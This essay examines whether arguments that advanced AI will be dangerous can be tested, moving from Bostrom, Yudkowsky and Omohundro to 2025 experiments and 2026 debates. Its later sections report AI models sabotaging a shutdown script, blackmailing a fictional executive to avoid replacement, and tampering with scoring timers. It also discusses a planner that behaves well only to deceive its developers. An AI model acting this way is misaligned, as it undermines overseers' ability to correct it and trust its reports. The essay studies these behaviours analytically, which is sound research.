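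The orthogonality thesis gives no probability that any real AI will have bad goals, and Bostrom noted that it does not imply that people could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choice. Like Yudkowsky's antipredictions, it yields a prediction only when combined with a claim about how people will build AIs. Bostrom made such a claim in passing. He thought it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, than one with human-like values. So far, developers have reached broad ability mainly by training models to imitate human writing, and these models discuss human values fluently. This seems to count against Bostrom's claim, but a defender can reply that predicting the next word is itself a simple target, and that a model can describe a value without holding it.

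### Smiles, from photographs to galaxies

Yudkowsky's example of an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiles began as a criticism of a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines.

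In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human one. He thought Yudkowsky was imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to make this distinction. Yudkowsky (2006) replied on a mailing list that a "galactic-size neural network" could make the same kind of mistake as the tank classifier, because it is a mistake only relative to what the programmers wanted. A young AI cannot make molecular smiles, so the programmers never get the chance to correct it for making them.

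In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky explained why examples alone cannot determine which category a system learns. If the training pictures show smiling people, labelled yes, and frowning people, cats, boats and cars, labelled no, then "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit the labels.

Many rules can fit the same examples. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible black-and-white pictures two pixels wide and two high, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules for sorting them into yes and no. After a teacher has labelled ten of the sixteen pictures, 2⁶ = 64 rules still fit, and the learner's design determines which one it picks. For pictures 256 pixels on each side, the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

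Real learners do not choose among these rules at random, or they would never recognise a new photograph. Researchers can measure how often they choose the rule a person would. Hibbard was right that a network can learn the distinction if its examples include both kinds of face. But an AI might recognise the difference and still have a goal that counts both.

Yudkowsky thought that even a perfect concept of a human smile would fail, because a superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard later accepted a similar point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), acknowledging that his AI would get more reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He cited work by Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey on this problem, but still rejected the smiley-face argument and called it moot.

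The example implies different behaviour at three levels of ability. A weak learner, which only sorts pictures, should make errors that look silly to people when it meets a kind of picture missing from its training. In 2010 anyone with a few thousand photographs could have tested this by training a network on smiling and frowning people, then trying it on masks, statues and people baring their teeth in pain. But most machine-learning researchers already expected such errors, so finding them would hardly have supported the institute over its critics.

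A more capable learner can act, and its score depends on the smiles it detects, so it should find the easiest way to detect them, perhaps by holding a photograph of a smile up to its own camera. Omohundro described a similar case, a chess robot that raises its score by editing its count of games won. The prediction about smiles assumes that the learner tries enough actions to find the trick, that the trick is easier than making people smile, and that nobody penalises it.

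By 2010 researchers had already seen a learner exploit a flawed reward. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding towards a goal, but they did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A more informative experiment would have trained progressively stronger learners on the same flawed score. Cheating should increase if stronger learners mainly get better at finding loopholes, and decrease if they mainly get better at working out what people meant and act on it.

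A commenter on *Magical Categories* argued that a very capable planner would behave well mainly to deceive its developers, because it would know they would stop it if they saw what it was trying to do. Suppose an AI that values smiles gets 10,000 a day through honest work, while control of the galaxy would bring it 10³⁰. Raising its chance of control by one in a billion is worth 10²¹ smiles, far more than it could ever get honestly. It should therefore pass up small tricks that a less capable learner would use, and visible cheating should first rise with ability and then fall. Nobody could check this in 2010, because no AI could model its trainers well enough.

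### Could happen or must happen

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala analysed predicted dates for AI. With ÓhÉigeartaigh, they then examined arguments like Omohundro's in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). The paper counted any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, even if it gave no date. It sorted predictions into timelines, scenarios, plans and general claims about AI, and examined what each relied on, such as a causal model, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument or an expert's judgement.

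Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a testable statement inside each argument, even one its author might not have chosen. The philosopher John Lucas, for example, had argued that no machine could match the human mind, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a true sentence about itself that it cannot prove. It is hard to say what a machine would be unable to do if Lucas were right, so they drew out a weaker, testable prediction that self-reference would cause problems for advanced AIs. They warned that anyone extracting predictions this way may be tempted to weaken an argument they like or exaggerate one they dislike.

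The three researchers next looked for assumptions the author had not stated. For models based on history, they imagined that events had gone differently and asked whether the model would still hold. Moore's law did well, but Hanson's series of growth jumps did badly because farming or industry could easily have begun at another time.

Predictions whose dates had passed were checked against the results. Nine volunteers judged Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, which had been split into 172 statements. Of their 531 judgements, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true". In one of his own counts, Kurzweil had credited himself with 127 out of 147, or 86 per cent.

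Omohundro had given no date, so Armstrong and colleagues' assessment of his thesis depended on finding its assumptions. They divided the thesis into a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that an AI of ordinary design could develop the drives. They thought this nearly certain, since each drive would help the AI achieve the goal it already had. The strong version is that such an AI very probably would develop them.

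They tested the strong version against people. If AIs can have any human motive, intelligent humans ought to show the same drives. Yet many people turn down powerful careers, and some avoid improving their own reasoning. The strong version must therefore assume either that AIs will have different motives from many humans, or that ordinary humans would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Omohundro's paper offered no real evidence for either. The comparison works better against the drive for self-improvement than against the drive for self-preservation, because most people do try to stay alive.

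Another assumption concerns utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. Omohundro relied on a theorem that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. In his example, somebody prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. If this person pays $50 for each move to a preferred city, they will be back where they started after three moves, having spent $150. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to notice and remove such weaknesses.

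Armstrong and colleagues gave four reasons why it might not:

- Calculating expected utility exactly is too expensive for any real agent, so the benefits would be only partial.
- An AI that does not fully understand its own values might permanently lose some of them by writing them down as a utility function.
- An agent that people could exploit in theory may lose little in practice. People buy poor extended warranties without losing all their money.
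- A group of agents might agree not to become more rational in this sense, in order to keep the group together.

They also pointed out that any series of choices maximises some utility function, if the function is complicated enough. For example, someone who circles between three cities forever may simply like travelling. To predict anything, Omohundro had to assume that AIs would have fairly simple utility functions and would sacrifice almost anything to maximise them. The three researchers found this assumption plausible but unproven.

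They concluded that Omohundro's claims were much better as warnings of what could happen than as statements of what must happen. They also thought his picture could be useful even if it was wrong, just as economists find supply and demand curves useful even though real buyers do not follow them exactly. The designer of an AI could explain how the AI differed from Omohundro's agent and why that difference made it safer.

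The same reasoning applied to the institute's broader claim that AIs would be dangerous unless people programmed them exceptionally well. The paper also cited the fact that critics had often proposed easy solutions and defenders had found a flaw every time. This is a good reason to distrust the next easy solution, but most of the people who found the flaws were also making the claim. The paper also thanked the Singularity Institute for its support. Even so, it came close to the list of premises that Kruel had asked for in 2010, though without probabilities.

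### Ngo asks for new predictions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on the same subject in written dialogues in 2021. Yudkowsky used expected utility to explain why capable AIs would be hard to keep harmless. Ngo accepted for the sake of argument that expected utility was a deep theory. But he thought deep theories usually turn out to have uses nobody had thought of, and he wanted examples of successful predictions of this kind.

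Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was judging expected utility by the standard of Newtonian gravity, which led astronomers to Neptune long after Newton's time. He thought expected utility was more like probability theory, and asked what new prediction probability had ever made. Ngo offered most applications of the central limit theorem as examples. The theorem explains why averages of many independent measurements form a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that, in that case, every optimisation algorithm that used expected utility should count as a success for his theory. Ngo found this better than nothing but unsatisfying, because he thought such algorithms used only shallow properties of the theory.

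An experiment could refute the claim that real AIs will come to resemble the agents in the theorem behind expected utility, but not the theorem itself, which is mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues had found the hidden assumptions in that claim. An algorithm that engineers designed to maximise expected reward is poor evidence on whether the claim is true, because they built in the resemblance.

In the discussion that followed, a reader offered a prediction about bacteria, many of which can turn one nutrient into another and back again. If evolution has made them efficient, they should switch off one of the two pathways to avoid wasting energy. If they run both, biologists should find that the apparent waste serves some purpose. If it serves none, that would count heavily against the theory. This could be tested in a laboratory, but success would support a claim about evolved organisms, and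 somebody would still have to show that training shapes AIs in the same way.

Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AIs would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could not think of any such predictions and said his view of the future gave him no reason to expect to know this.

### Experiments on shutdown and cheating

By 2025 language models could read instructions, run programs and reason about their own situation, so researchers could test parts of the early claims directly. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, o3 received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the computer down. It sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not mention shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was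 instructed to allow the shutdown.

Nobody had given o3 a goal of surviving, so the first result is what Omohundro's argument implies for a system with unfinished work and a way to continue. In the second, a single sentence counteracted most of the tendency. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then stated in the instructions that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. They thought conflicting instructions had confused o3 and that it was not trying to preserve itself.

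Based on the formula for the chess robot, researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling the model that it has either two problems left or two thousand. If the model is weighing what it would lose, it should resist more often when it has two thousand left, whereas the number should make little difference if it has merely learned to remove obstacles to a task.

Anthropic tested a more elaborate situation in June 2025, giving models control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the AI that afternoon and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures are weak evidence of how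 often blackmail would happen in ordinary use.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AIs can do, studied how often o3 cheated on programming and research tasks. In one set, where o3 could usually see how the scoring worked, it cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent), for example by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent). These results fit the prediction that a capable learner should exploit its scoring when a trick is available.

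METR also asked o3, after it had cheated, whether its behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no ten times out of ten. This bears on a dispute Barnett took up in 2023 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Some critics thought GPT-4's common sense refuted the institute, because its old stories featured machines that misunderstood simple wishes. The institute's defenders replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values and had doubted that it would care about them. Barnett argued more narrowly that GPT-4 had made it much easier than the institute expected to specify what people value in a form that a computer can use.

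The METR result supports the defenders' distinction, since o3 could recognise what the user wanted and still do something else. But it doesn't refute Barnett's argument, because if a model can reliably judge that work is cheating, developers can use that judgement in training. This would have been impossible with Hibbard's smile detectors.

### Alien drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares think cases like these support their view that training gives AIs strange goals that only partly overlap with being helpful. They list six kinds of behaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extreme flattery by ChatGPT, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say the list is just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts.

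*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that every item on the list is "distinctly human". People blackmail, cheat and flatter one another, and Hitler was human too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think the evidence fits a theory of human drives better. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AIs every day in situations absent from the training data without catching them plotting to kill everyone.

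They also question the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares use to explain why goals go wrong. In that comparison, evolution rewarded people for having descendants and produced people who like ice cream. But evolution can change only genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like raising a child. Someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too, so they conclude that people mostly get what they train for.

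S.K., a commenter who reposted the essay with objections, offered a case that looks less human, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also doubted that human drives would be much comfort, since many ordinary Germans had them and supported the Nazis.

The early claims could hold even for AIs with humanlike motives. Omohundro expected the drives in agents with almost any goal, and cited the human self-improvement industry, worth $8 billion a year, as support. A model that resisted replacement because it had learned a human attachment to life would still fit the prediction. Human motives matter more for the claim about values, because an AI that had learned people's better motives along with their faults might treat people decently.

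Blackmail in Anthropic's experiment does little to decide between the two theories. A model might threaten the executive because it had calculated how to avoid replacement, or because it was continuing the story as a human thriller writer would. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. A model that was only acting out a story should not behave so much better when it recognises the fiction, though it may have learned that testers reward good behaviour.

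Other experiments could distinguish between the theories more clearly. Researchers could replace the affair and the deadline with dull office business that gives the model the same chance to avoid replacement. They could also train a model on text without stories about rebellious machines. If resistance largely disappeared, the model had probably learned it from human writing. If it persisted, and grew as the model had more to lose, Omohundro's explanation would be more plausible.

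Barnett and his colleagues accept that flattery and cheating are among the most plausible future risks, because existing AIs already do both. This is close to the weak version of Omohundro's thesis, that an AI could develop harmful tendencies nobody intended. They reject the strong version, that as AIs grow more capable, such tendencies become very likely and lead to catastrophe. Bostrom's prediction about trends is relevant to that disagreement. Researchers can test it by running the same experiments on each new generation of models, as long as they can tell when a model has detected the test.

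## Whether the reply made the position unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that if Yudkowsky and Soares can make predictions only about superintelligences, and none about the systems that come before them, their theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". People who call the institute's position unfalsifiable may mean any of three things:

1. No observation could ever count against it.
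2. Some observations could, but nobody could make them safely and in time.
3. The people who hold it treat every result as compatible with it.

A theory can make excellent predictions while its supporters ignore the failures, so these charges need separate answers.

### Could anything count against it?

The institute's position is falsifiable. It would be wrong if people gave a vastly superhuman AI carelessly chosen goals, let it run freely for decades and came to no harm. The outcomes that Yudkowsky ruled out in 2008 would also count against his takeoff claims.

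Some wordings of the position come closer to being unfalsifiable. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) defines a hypothesis based on Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The "weak version" of the hypothesis is that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", will result in human extinction. If an AI pursued some goal for ten years and everyone survived, a believer could still reply that the pursuit was not extreme enough, just as a believer in takeoff can say that a stalled program was not smart enough. The paper takes no side on whether the hypothesis is true, but distinguishes it from a quantitative version. That version would specify how much optimisation causes harm, so unlike the weak version, it could fail at a particular level.

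Requiring strict contradiction is also too demanding a test for a claim about probability. Someone who gives extinction an 80 per cent chance is not refuted if people survive, just as a dry day does not refute a forecaster who gave rain an 80 per cent chance. But survival would count more heavily against a more confident prediction of catastrophe. If one person gives catastrophe a probability of 99 per cent and another gives it 20 per cent, survival has a probability of 1 per cent on the first view and 80 per cent on the second, so it would favour the second view by 80 to 1.

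### Two tests that nobody could risk

Physicists have twice had to judge whether an experiment was too dangerous to try. One was the first atomic bomb test, which some of those involved feared might ignite the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Arthur Compton, who led the wartime research in Chicago, thought it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

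For the fire to spread, nitrogen nuclei in the heated air would have to collide and react, releasing enough energy to heat the air around them. But the nuclei share their energy with electrons, which radiate it away, and most of the radiation escapes because air is transparent. The physicists therefore compared the energy the reactions would release with the energy the electrons would radiate.

Nobody had measured how often hot nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed that nuclei reacted whenever they collided with enough energy, and that every reaction had a high yield. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, however, so they also estimated what it would take to reach the most worrying temperature. They considered a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, which contains about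 4 × 10^31 nuclei. At that temperature each nucleus would have an average energy of 15 MeV, a unit physicists use for single particles. A kilogram of fissioned material releases about 4 × 10^26 MeV, so heating the nuclei alone would take

(4 × 10^31 × 15) / (4 × 10^26) = 1.5 million kilograms

The bomb tested in July 1945 fissioned roughly one kilogram of material. A mistake that tripled its power, like the one at Castle Bravo, would have made little difference because the safety margin was so large. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculations only in 1946, after the first bombs had exploded. They still thought the argument was complex and had too little experimental support, and they recommended more work.

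The other case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Kruel used a similar example in 2010, saying that if somebody told him a collider had a 75 per cent chance of destroying the universe, he would ask where the number came from and what unaffiliated experts thought.

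Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, based their answer on collisions that happen naturally. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth. To match a collision in the LHC, where two beams meet head-on, a cosmic ray needs an energy of about 10^17 electronvolts. About 5 × 10^-14 rays with at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10^18 square centimetres and is about 1.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so the total is

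(5 × 10^-14) × (5 × 10^18) × (1.4 × 10^17) = 3.5 × 10^22

The LHC's two main detectors were each expected to have about 10^17 collisions. The equivalent of more than 100,000 LHC programmes had therefore already occurred naturally on Earth without destroying it.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that a black hole created by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one created at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. The Earth or the Sun would stop even a fast black hole if it had an electric charge. To rule out danger from uncharged ones, the reviewers turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop those too. Cosmic rays have been hitting these stars throughout their lives, and the stars still exist.

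According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, CERN's previous review in 2003 had relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate, which no experiment had directly observed. The new argument ultimately depended on eight white dwarfs, and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee called it "proof". Outsiders had reason to be careful, since four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's theory division. But astronomers anywhere could check whether the stars were there.

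In June 2008, Yudkowsky had also contrasted the Los Alamos safety calculation with a safety review of RHIC, an earlier American collider. In the later discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, a reader took his lesson to be that reality must come before public relations when humanity's survival is at stake.

### What could replace the experiment for AI?

AI developers can copy the worst-case reasoning used at Los Alamos by assuming that a model has bad goals and measuring whether it is capable of serious harm. If it clearly is not, they do not yet need to know its goals. This method works for weak systems, but not for the ones that most worried the institute.

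No theory of AI is as well tested as the physics in these two cases. Nobody can calculate from a network's training what the network will do once it has much more power. There is at least one natural experiment with general intelligence, the human species. A commenter on a 2026 repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* pointed out that early humans were cleverer than other animals without dominating them, until *Homo sapiens* suddenly spread across the world and caused havoc. This suggests that a gain in intelligence can bring a sudden gain in power. The human case is weak evidence about the goals of trained AIs, because nobody trained humans to serve other species.

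Everyday use provides far more cases, and Barnett and his colleagues take AIs' good record there as evidence that they are not secretly hostile. S.K. answers that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. Cosmic rays posed a similar problem, because their products differed from the LHC's in the way that mattered most. Physicists solved that problem by finding stars where the difference was irrelevant. AI researchers would need a situation where a model wrongly believes it could take over. They can build one, but the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason.

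The physics cases also differ from the AI dispute in who bore the burden of proof. The people running the experiments tried to show that disaster was practically impossible, without waiting for anyone else to show that it was likely, whereas Kruel asked the person giving the warning for evidence. His demand suits someone who says that AI has a 75 per cent chance of killing everyone, who should be able to justify the number, but the case for delaying AI needs only a substantial risk that nobody can rule out. S.K. argues that it would be a bad idea to build an AI with a 20 per cent chance of committing genocide, even if it had an 80 per cent chance of creating a utopia. The difficulty of testing therefore weakens the institute's grounds for confidence more than its case for caution.

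### Why a formal model is hard to build

Kovarik and colleagues thought nobody should test the extinction hypothesis directly unless they were already confident it was false. Even indirect tests, they wrote, typically require building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. They therefore looked for a theoretical substitute and asked what a mathematical model would need to include.

They illustrate their method with a rocket. Alice has aimed it at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still be useful for checking Bob's argument, but it must include the Moon's motion.

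The researchers applied this method to an argument much like MIRI's, in which an AI with a slightly wrong goal takes apart the surroundings people need and gets around any restrictions. The table lists the conditions a model must meet to test this argument rigorously, with an example that fails each one.

| Condition | Example that fails |
|---|---|
| Human concepts such as "harm" are not basic parts of the model | A model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
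| The AI can change or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual conference space whose parts are inert |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant part of the universe without humans |
| The AI has a way around restrictions, such as influencing people or copying itself | A model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |
| Its makers tried to represent the real situation fairly accurately | Chess as a model of a war between medieval kingdoms |
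| Experts can find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is one | The real world |

Some versions of poker meet the last condition, but they contain nothing like human extinction. Each of the other conditions tends to make a model more complicated and therefore harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues concluded that extinction from AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real. The same difficulty would also prevent optimists from proving that AI is safe.

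The conclusion applies to a rigorous test of the whole argument in a single model. The three researchers accept that a model too complicated to solve could still be useful for experiments, and that people might learn something by splitting the question into smaller ones. For example, a simulated robot with an off switch can help researchers study when resisting shutdown benefits the robot, even if the simulation contains no people. Somebody would still have to show that the answers hold when all the parts of the problem are combined.

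### What good behaviour is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the behaviour of today's AIs could matter. Let H be the hypothesis that advanced AI would turn on people, and E the observation that today's systems behave well. Suppose someone starts with even odds on H.

A defender of the institute might expect weak systems to behave well in almost any case. The defender gives E a probability of 0.95 if H is true and 0.99 if it is false. The two possible results are then:

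P(H|E) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 0.49

P(H|not-E) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 0.83

Good behaviour barely lowers the probability of H, while bad behaviour raises it a great deal. This asymmetry is fair because the defender expects good behaviour 97 per cent of the time. The small fall is so much more likely than the large rise that the average probability of H, weighted by the likelihood of each outcome, is still 0.5.

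A critic might think that if advanced AI were going to turn on people, today's systems would show signs of it about half the time. The critic therefore gives E a probability of only 0.5 if H is true:

P(H|E) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99) ≈ 0.34

The defender and the critic have seen the same evidence and applied the same rule correctly, but they disagree about how probable good behaviour would be if advanced AI were dangerous. H is open to evidence on either set of numbers, but only if people choose the numbers before they see the result. Otherwise, they can always choose 0.95 after good behaviour and 0.5 after bad behaviour.

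They also have to agree on what counts as good behaviour. In laboratory tests, some models sabotaged a shutdown script or blackmailed a fictional executive. These results contradict E if it covers such tests, but not if it means only that no AI has tried to seize power in ordinary use.

On the defender's numbers, twenty independent observations of good behaviour would together lower the probability of H from 50 to about 30 per cent. But observations of twenty models with similar training are not independent, and if none of the models could gain anything by rebelling, the twentieth observation adds very little to the first.

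Barnett and his colleagues compare suspicion of a friendly AI to suspicion of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. This is right about coworkers because people know from long experience that poisoners are extremely rare. Suppose that one coworker in ten million is a poisoner, and that a poisoner is ten times as likely as anyone else to bring cookies. The cookies then raise the probability of poison only to about one in a million. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs more capable than people, so the comparison mostly helps someone who already thinks a treacherous AI is very unlikely.

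A proposal on LessWrong would make people commit to their predictions in advance. Two experts who disagree, such as Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would look for an experiment on which they predict different results. The proposal cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that many experts misremember their forecasts, believing they gave what happened a higher probability than they did.

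### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Barnett had complained in 2024 about the lack of predictions, after MIRI asked governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch" to halt AI development. He thought that several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction this century above 80 per cent without a global pause. His own estimate was below 20 per cent. He argued that anyone whose model of the world justified such confidence should be able to make new predictions about the years before the disaster, and that MIRI's researchers rarely did.

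Yudkowsky's answer to such complaints is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Barnett called this a cop-out, but other commenters defended it with examples. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. People playing against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves, but they can be sure it will beat them.

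These examples show that a forecaster can know how something will end without knowing how it will get there. But people know these endings from experience. Physicists have measured the decay of enormous numbers of atoms, and chess programs have a long record of beating humans. Barnett similarly argued that chemists can often predict the final state of a reaction because they have strong theory and evidence. He had seen no comparable reason to expect a particular final state after AGI.

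Another commenter said that a good long-range forecast usually implies forecasts for earlier dates. A climate forecast for 2100 normally comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear in the sky before impact.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected to the word "unfalsifiable". He said that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety make the same predictions until it is too late, no earlier observation can favour either, and both are equally unfalsifiable. A critic who rejects the theory of doom must then have some other reason, such as a low prior probability. Kokotajlo pointed out that the mainstream theories of cosmology give a tiny probability to almost any experience, so no observation strictly contradicts them either.

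A commenter answered Kokotajlo with three theories about the sky. One implies that it is green, another that it is not, and a third that it could be either. These theories make different predictions, so they should all be falsifiable by Kokotajlo's definition. But no colour could contradict the third theory. The commenter preferred to call theories with the same predictions "indistinguishable" and to keep the usual meaning of "unfalsifiable".

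Suppose a vague theory gives green and not-green skies a probability of 50 per cent each, while a rival theory rules out green. A blue sky then favours the rival by two to one. No observation can refute the vague theory, but it becomes less probable relative to a bolder rival whenever the rival's prediction is correct. If two theories give every observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so no observation can favour either theory, however precise they are.

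The commenter's other example was the prediction that Jesus will come again. His arrival tomorrow would refute anyone who said he would not come, but his absence would refute nobody. Kokotajlo replied that each day without him is slight evidence against the prediction. The strength of that evidence depends on the dates the believer commits to. Suppose someone gives even odds to a theory that AI will cause a catastrophe within fifty years, with the same chance in each year. After 25 years without a catastrophe, the theory's probability has fallen to 33 per cent, and after 45 years to 9 per cent. A believer who gives no range of dates never has to lower the probability. The institute had good reasons for doubting anyone's dates, but its refusal to give any made this kind of gradual test impossible.

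Kokotajlo's forecasts show that people who expect disaster can still make testable predictions. He described his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, and put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad above 50 per cent. Barnett said he would not call these views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

In another exchange on LessWrong, a defender compared people who expect doom to someone who says that a fire will grow and kill a dog. As the fire grows, this person is doing better than people who expected it to go out, but its growth does not refute someone who expected it to grow and somehow spare the dog. Similarly, progress in AI counts against people who thought that machines would never become so capable, but not against optimists who expected capable AI to be safe.

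This also limits what the institute can claim for its early successes. A commenter listed what its first blog post, from 2007, implied an AI could do, including earning money and proving the Riemann hypothesis. One of these has come true. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof that Alpöge found with Claude. But the post's statements were about what was possible, so they would not have been refuted if AI had failed to do these things by a particular year. They also support only the claim that AI can be powerful, which Barnett accepts.

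### Do its supporters accept every result?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make this charge most directly. They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or predict that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly. Yet when new evidence seemed to challenge their views, the two men "consistently argued" that their theories had always been compatible with it.

This charge is too sweeping when applied to Yudkowsky. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against AlphaGo, and that AI had scaled and generalised sooner than he had argued. But these admissions concerned how fast AI would progress and how it would be built. The charge is harder to answer when it concerns whether AIs will have bad goals.

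If Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of alien drives predicts the cases of badly behaved models they list, the absence of such cases would have counted against it. Suppose the theory and its rival start out equally likely, and the probability of these cases is 90 per cent under the theory and 50 per cent under its rival. Seeing the cases raises the theory's probability to 64 per cent, but not seeing them would have lowered it to 17 per cent. One LessWrong reader was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would not have changed their minds if none of the cases had happened. If so, the cases should not have made them more confident either.

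The two men also call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because developers train them to imitate people and to seem friendly. This is a good reason not to trust an AI that says it is friendly, but also to be cautious about treating blackmail by an AI as evidence, since the AI may be imitating a character. They cannot fairly discount good behaviour as imitation while taking bad behaviour at face value.

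A prediction also counts for less if rivals would have made it too. In the 2026 discussion, a commenter argued that Yudkowsky deserved little credit for expecting AIs to exploit their rewards, because researchers already knew about the problem. In one of the commenter's examples, from 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to drive forward and then reverse along one straight section.

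Another argument holds that if MIRI's researchers grew more certain of disaster as they watched AI develop, they must have seen something that was more probable on their view than on others. Seeing the opposite should then have made them less certain. A more sympathetic commenter replied that people can also learn by reasoning, as a mathematician does when finding a proof. This commenter had become more pessimistic partly after seeing others propose safety plans with obvious flaws, and predicted that the field would still lack a clear theory of how to align AI. Anyone can check that prediction, but it is mainly about researchers, and AI could turn out to be safe even if nobody has a theory that explains why.

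MIRI could answer the charge most directly by publishing a list of results that would lower its estimate of the danger, with a probability for each.

### Do optimistic forecasts do better?

Optimists can also explain away unwelcome results. Barnett and his colleagues hold that AI becomes safer through repeated corrections. They can count every fixed fault as support for this view and say that the next version will fix any fault that persists. To make this view testable, they would have to name a fault and say how much rarer it should become after a given number of versions. An entirely new kind of disaster would count against their view that the most plausible risks have precedents in existing AIs, but that evidence might come too late to help anyone.

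Their claim that people mostly get what they train for is easier to test. Researchers could train a model to hold an unusual value, put it in situations unlike those in its training, and see whether it still acts on that value. The researchers would still have to argue that the result applies to an AI powerful enough to ignore them.

In 2024 Barnett expected the main risks to arise long after people had gradually handed most work and control to AIs. A peaceful decade would therefore do little to confirm his view of those risks, just as it would do little to refute MIRI's.

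Some optimists are also more confident than their evidence allows. In the discussion of the 2026 repost, a commenter put the chance that one being would dominate all others within ten years below 0.001 per cent, noting that even Elon Musk's fortune was only about half a per cent of the value of all listed companies. When another reader questioned the figure, the commenter called it "just a guess" but stood by it. Musk's share of the world's wealth is some evidence about how power is divided among people, but little evidence about an AI that could copy and improve itself. Moving from 10 per cent to 0.001 per cent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11,000, compared with 891 for moving from 10 per cent to 99 per cent.

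The commenter was at least willing to bet, and discussed terms with a more worried reader. The commenter would pay the reader $1,000 immediately. If AI had not transformed the world by the end of 2034, the reader would pay back twice as much, adjusted for growth in world stock markets. The reader should accept if they think the chance of a transformation by then is more than 50 per cent. The commenter allowed for a 25 per cent chance of not being repaid, so should accept only if they think the chance of a transformation is less than one in three.

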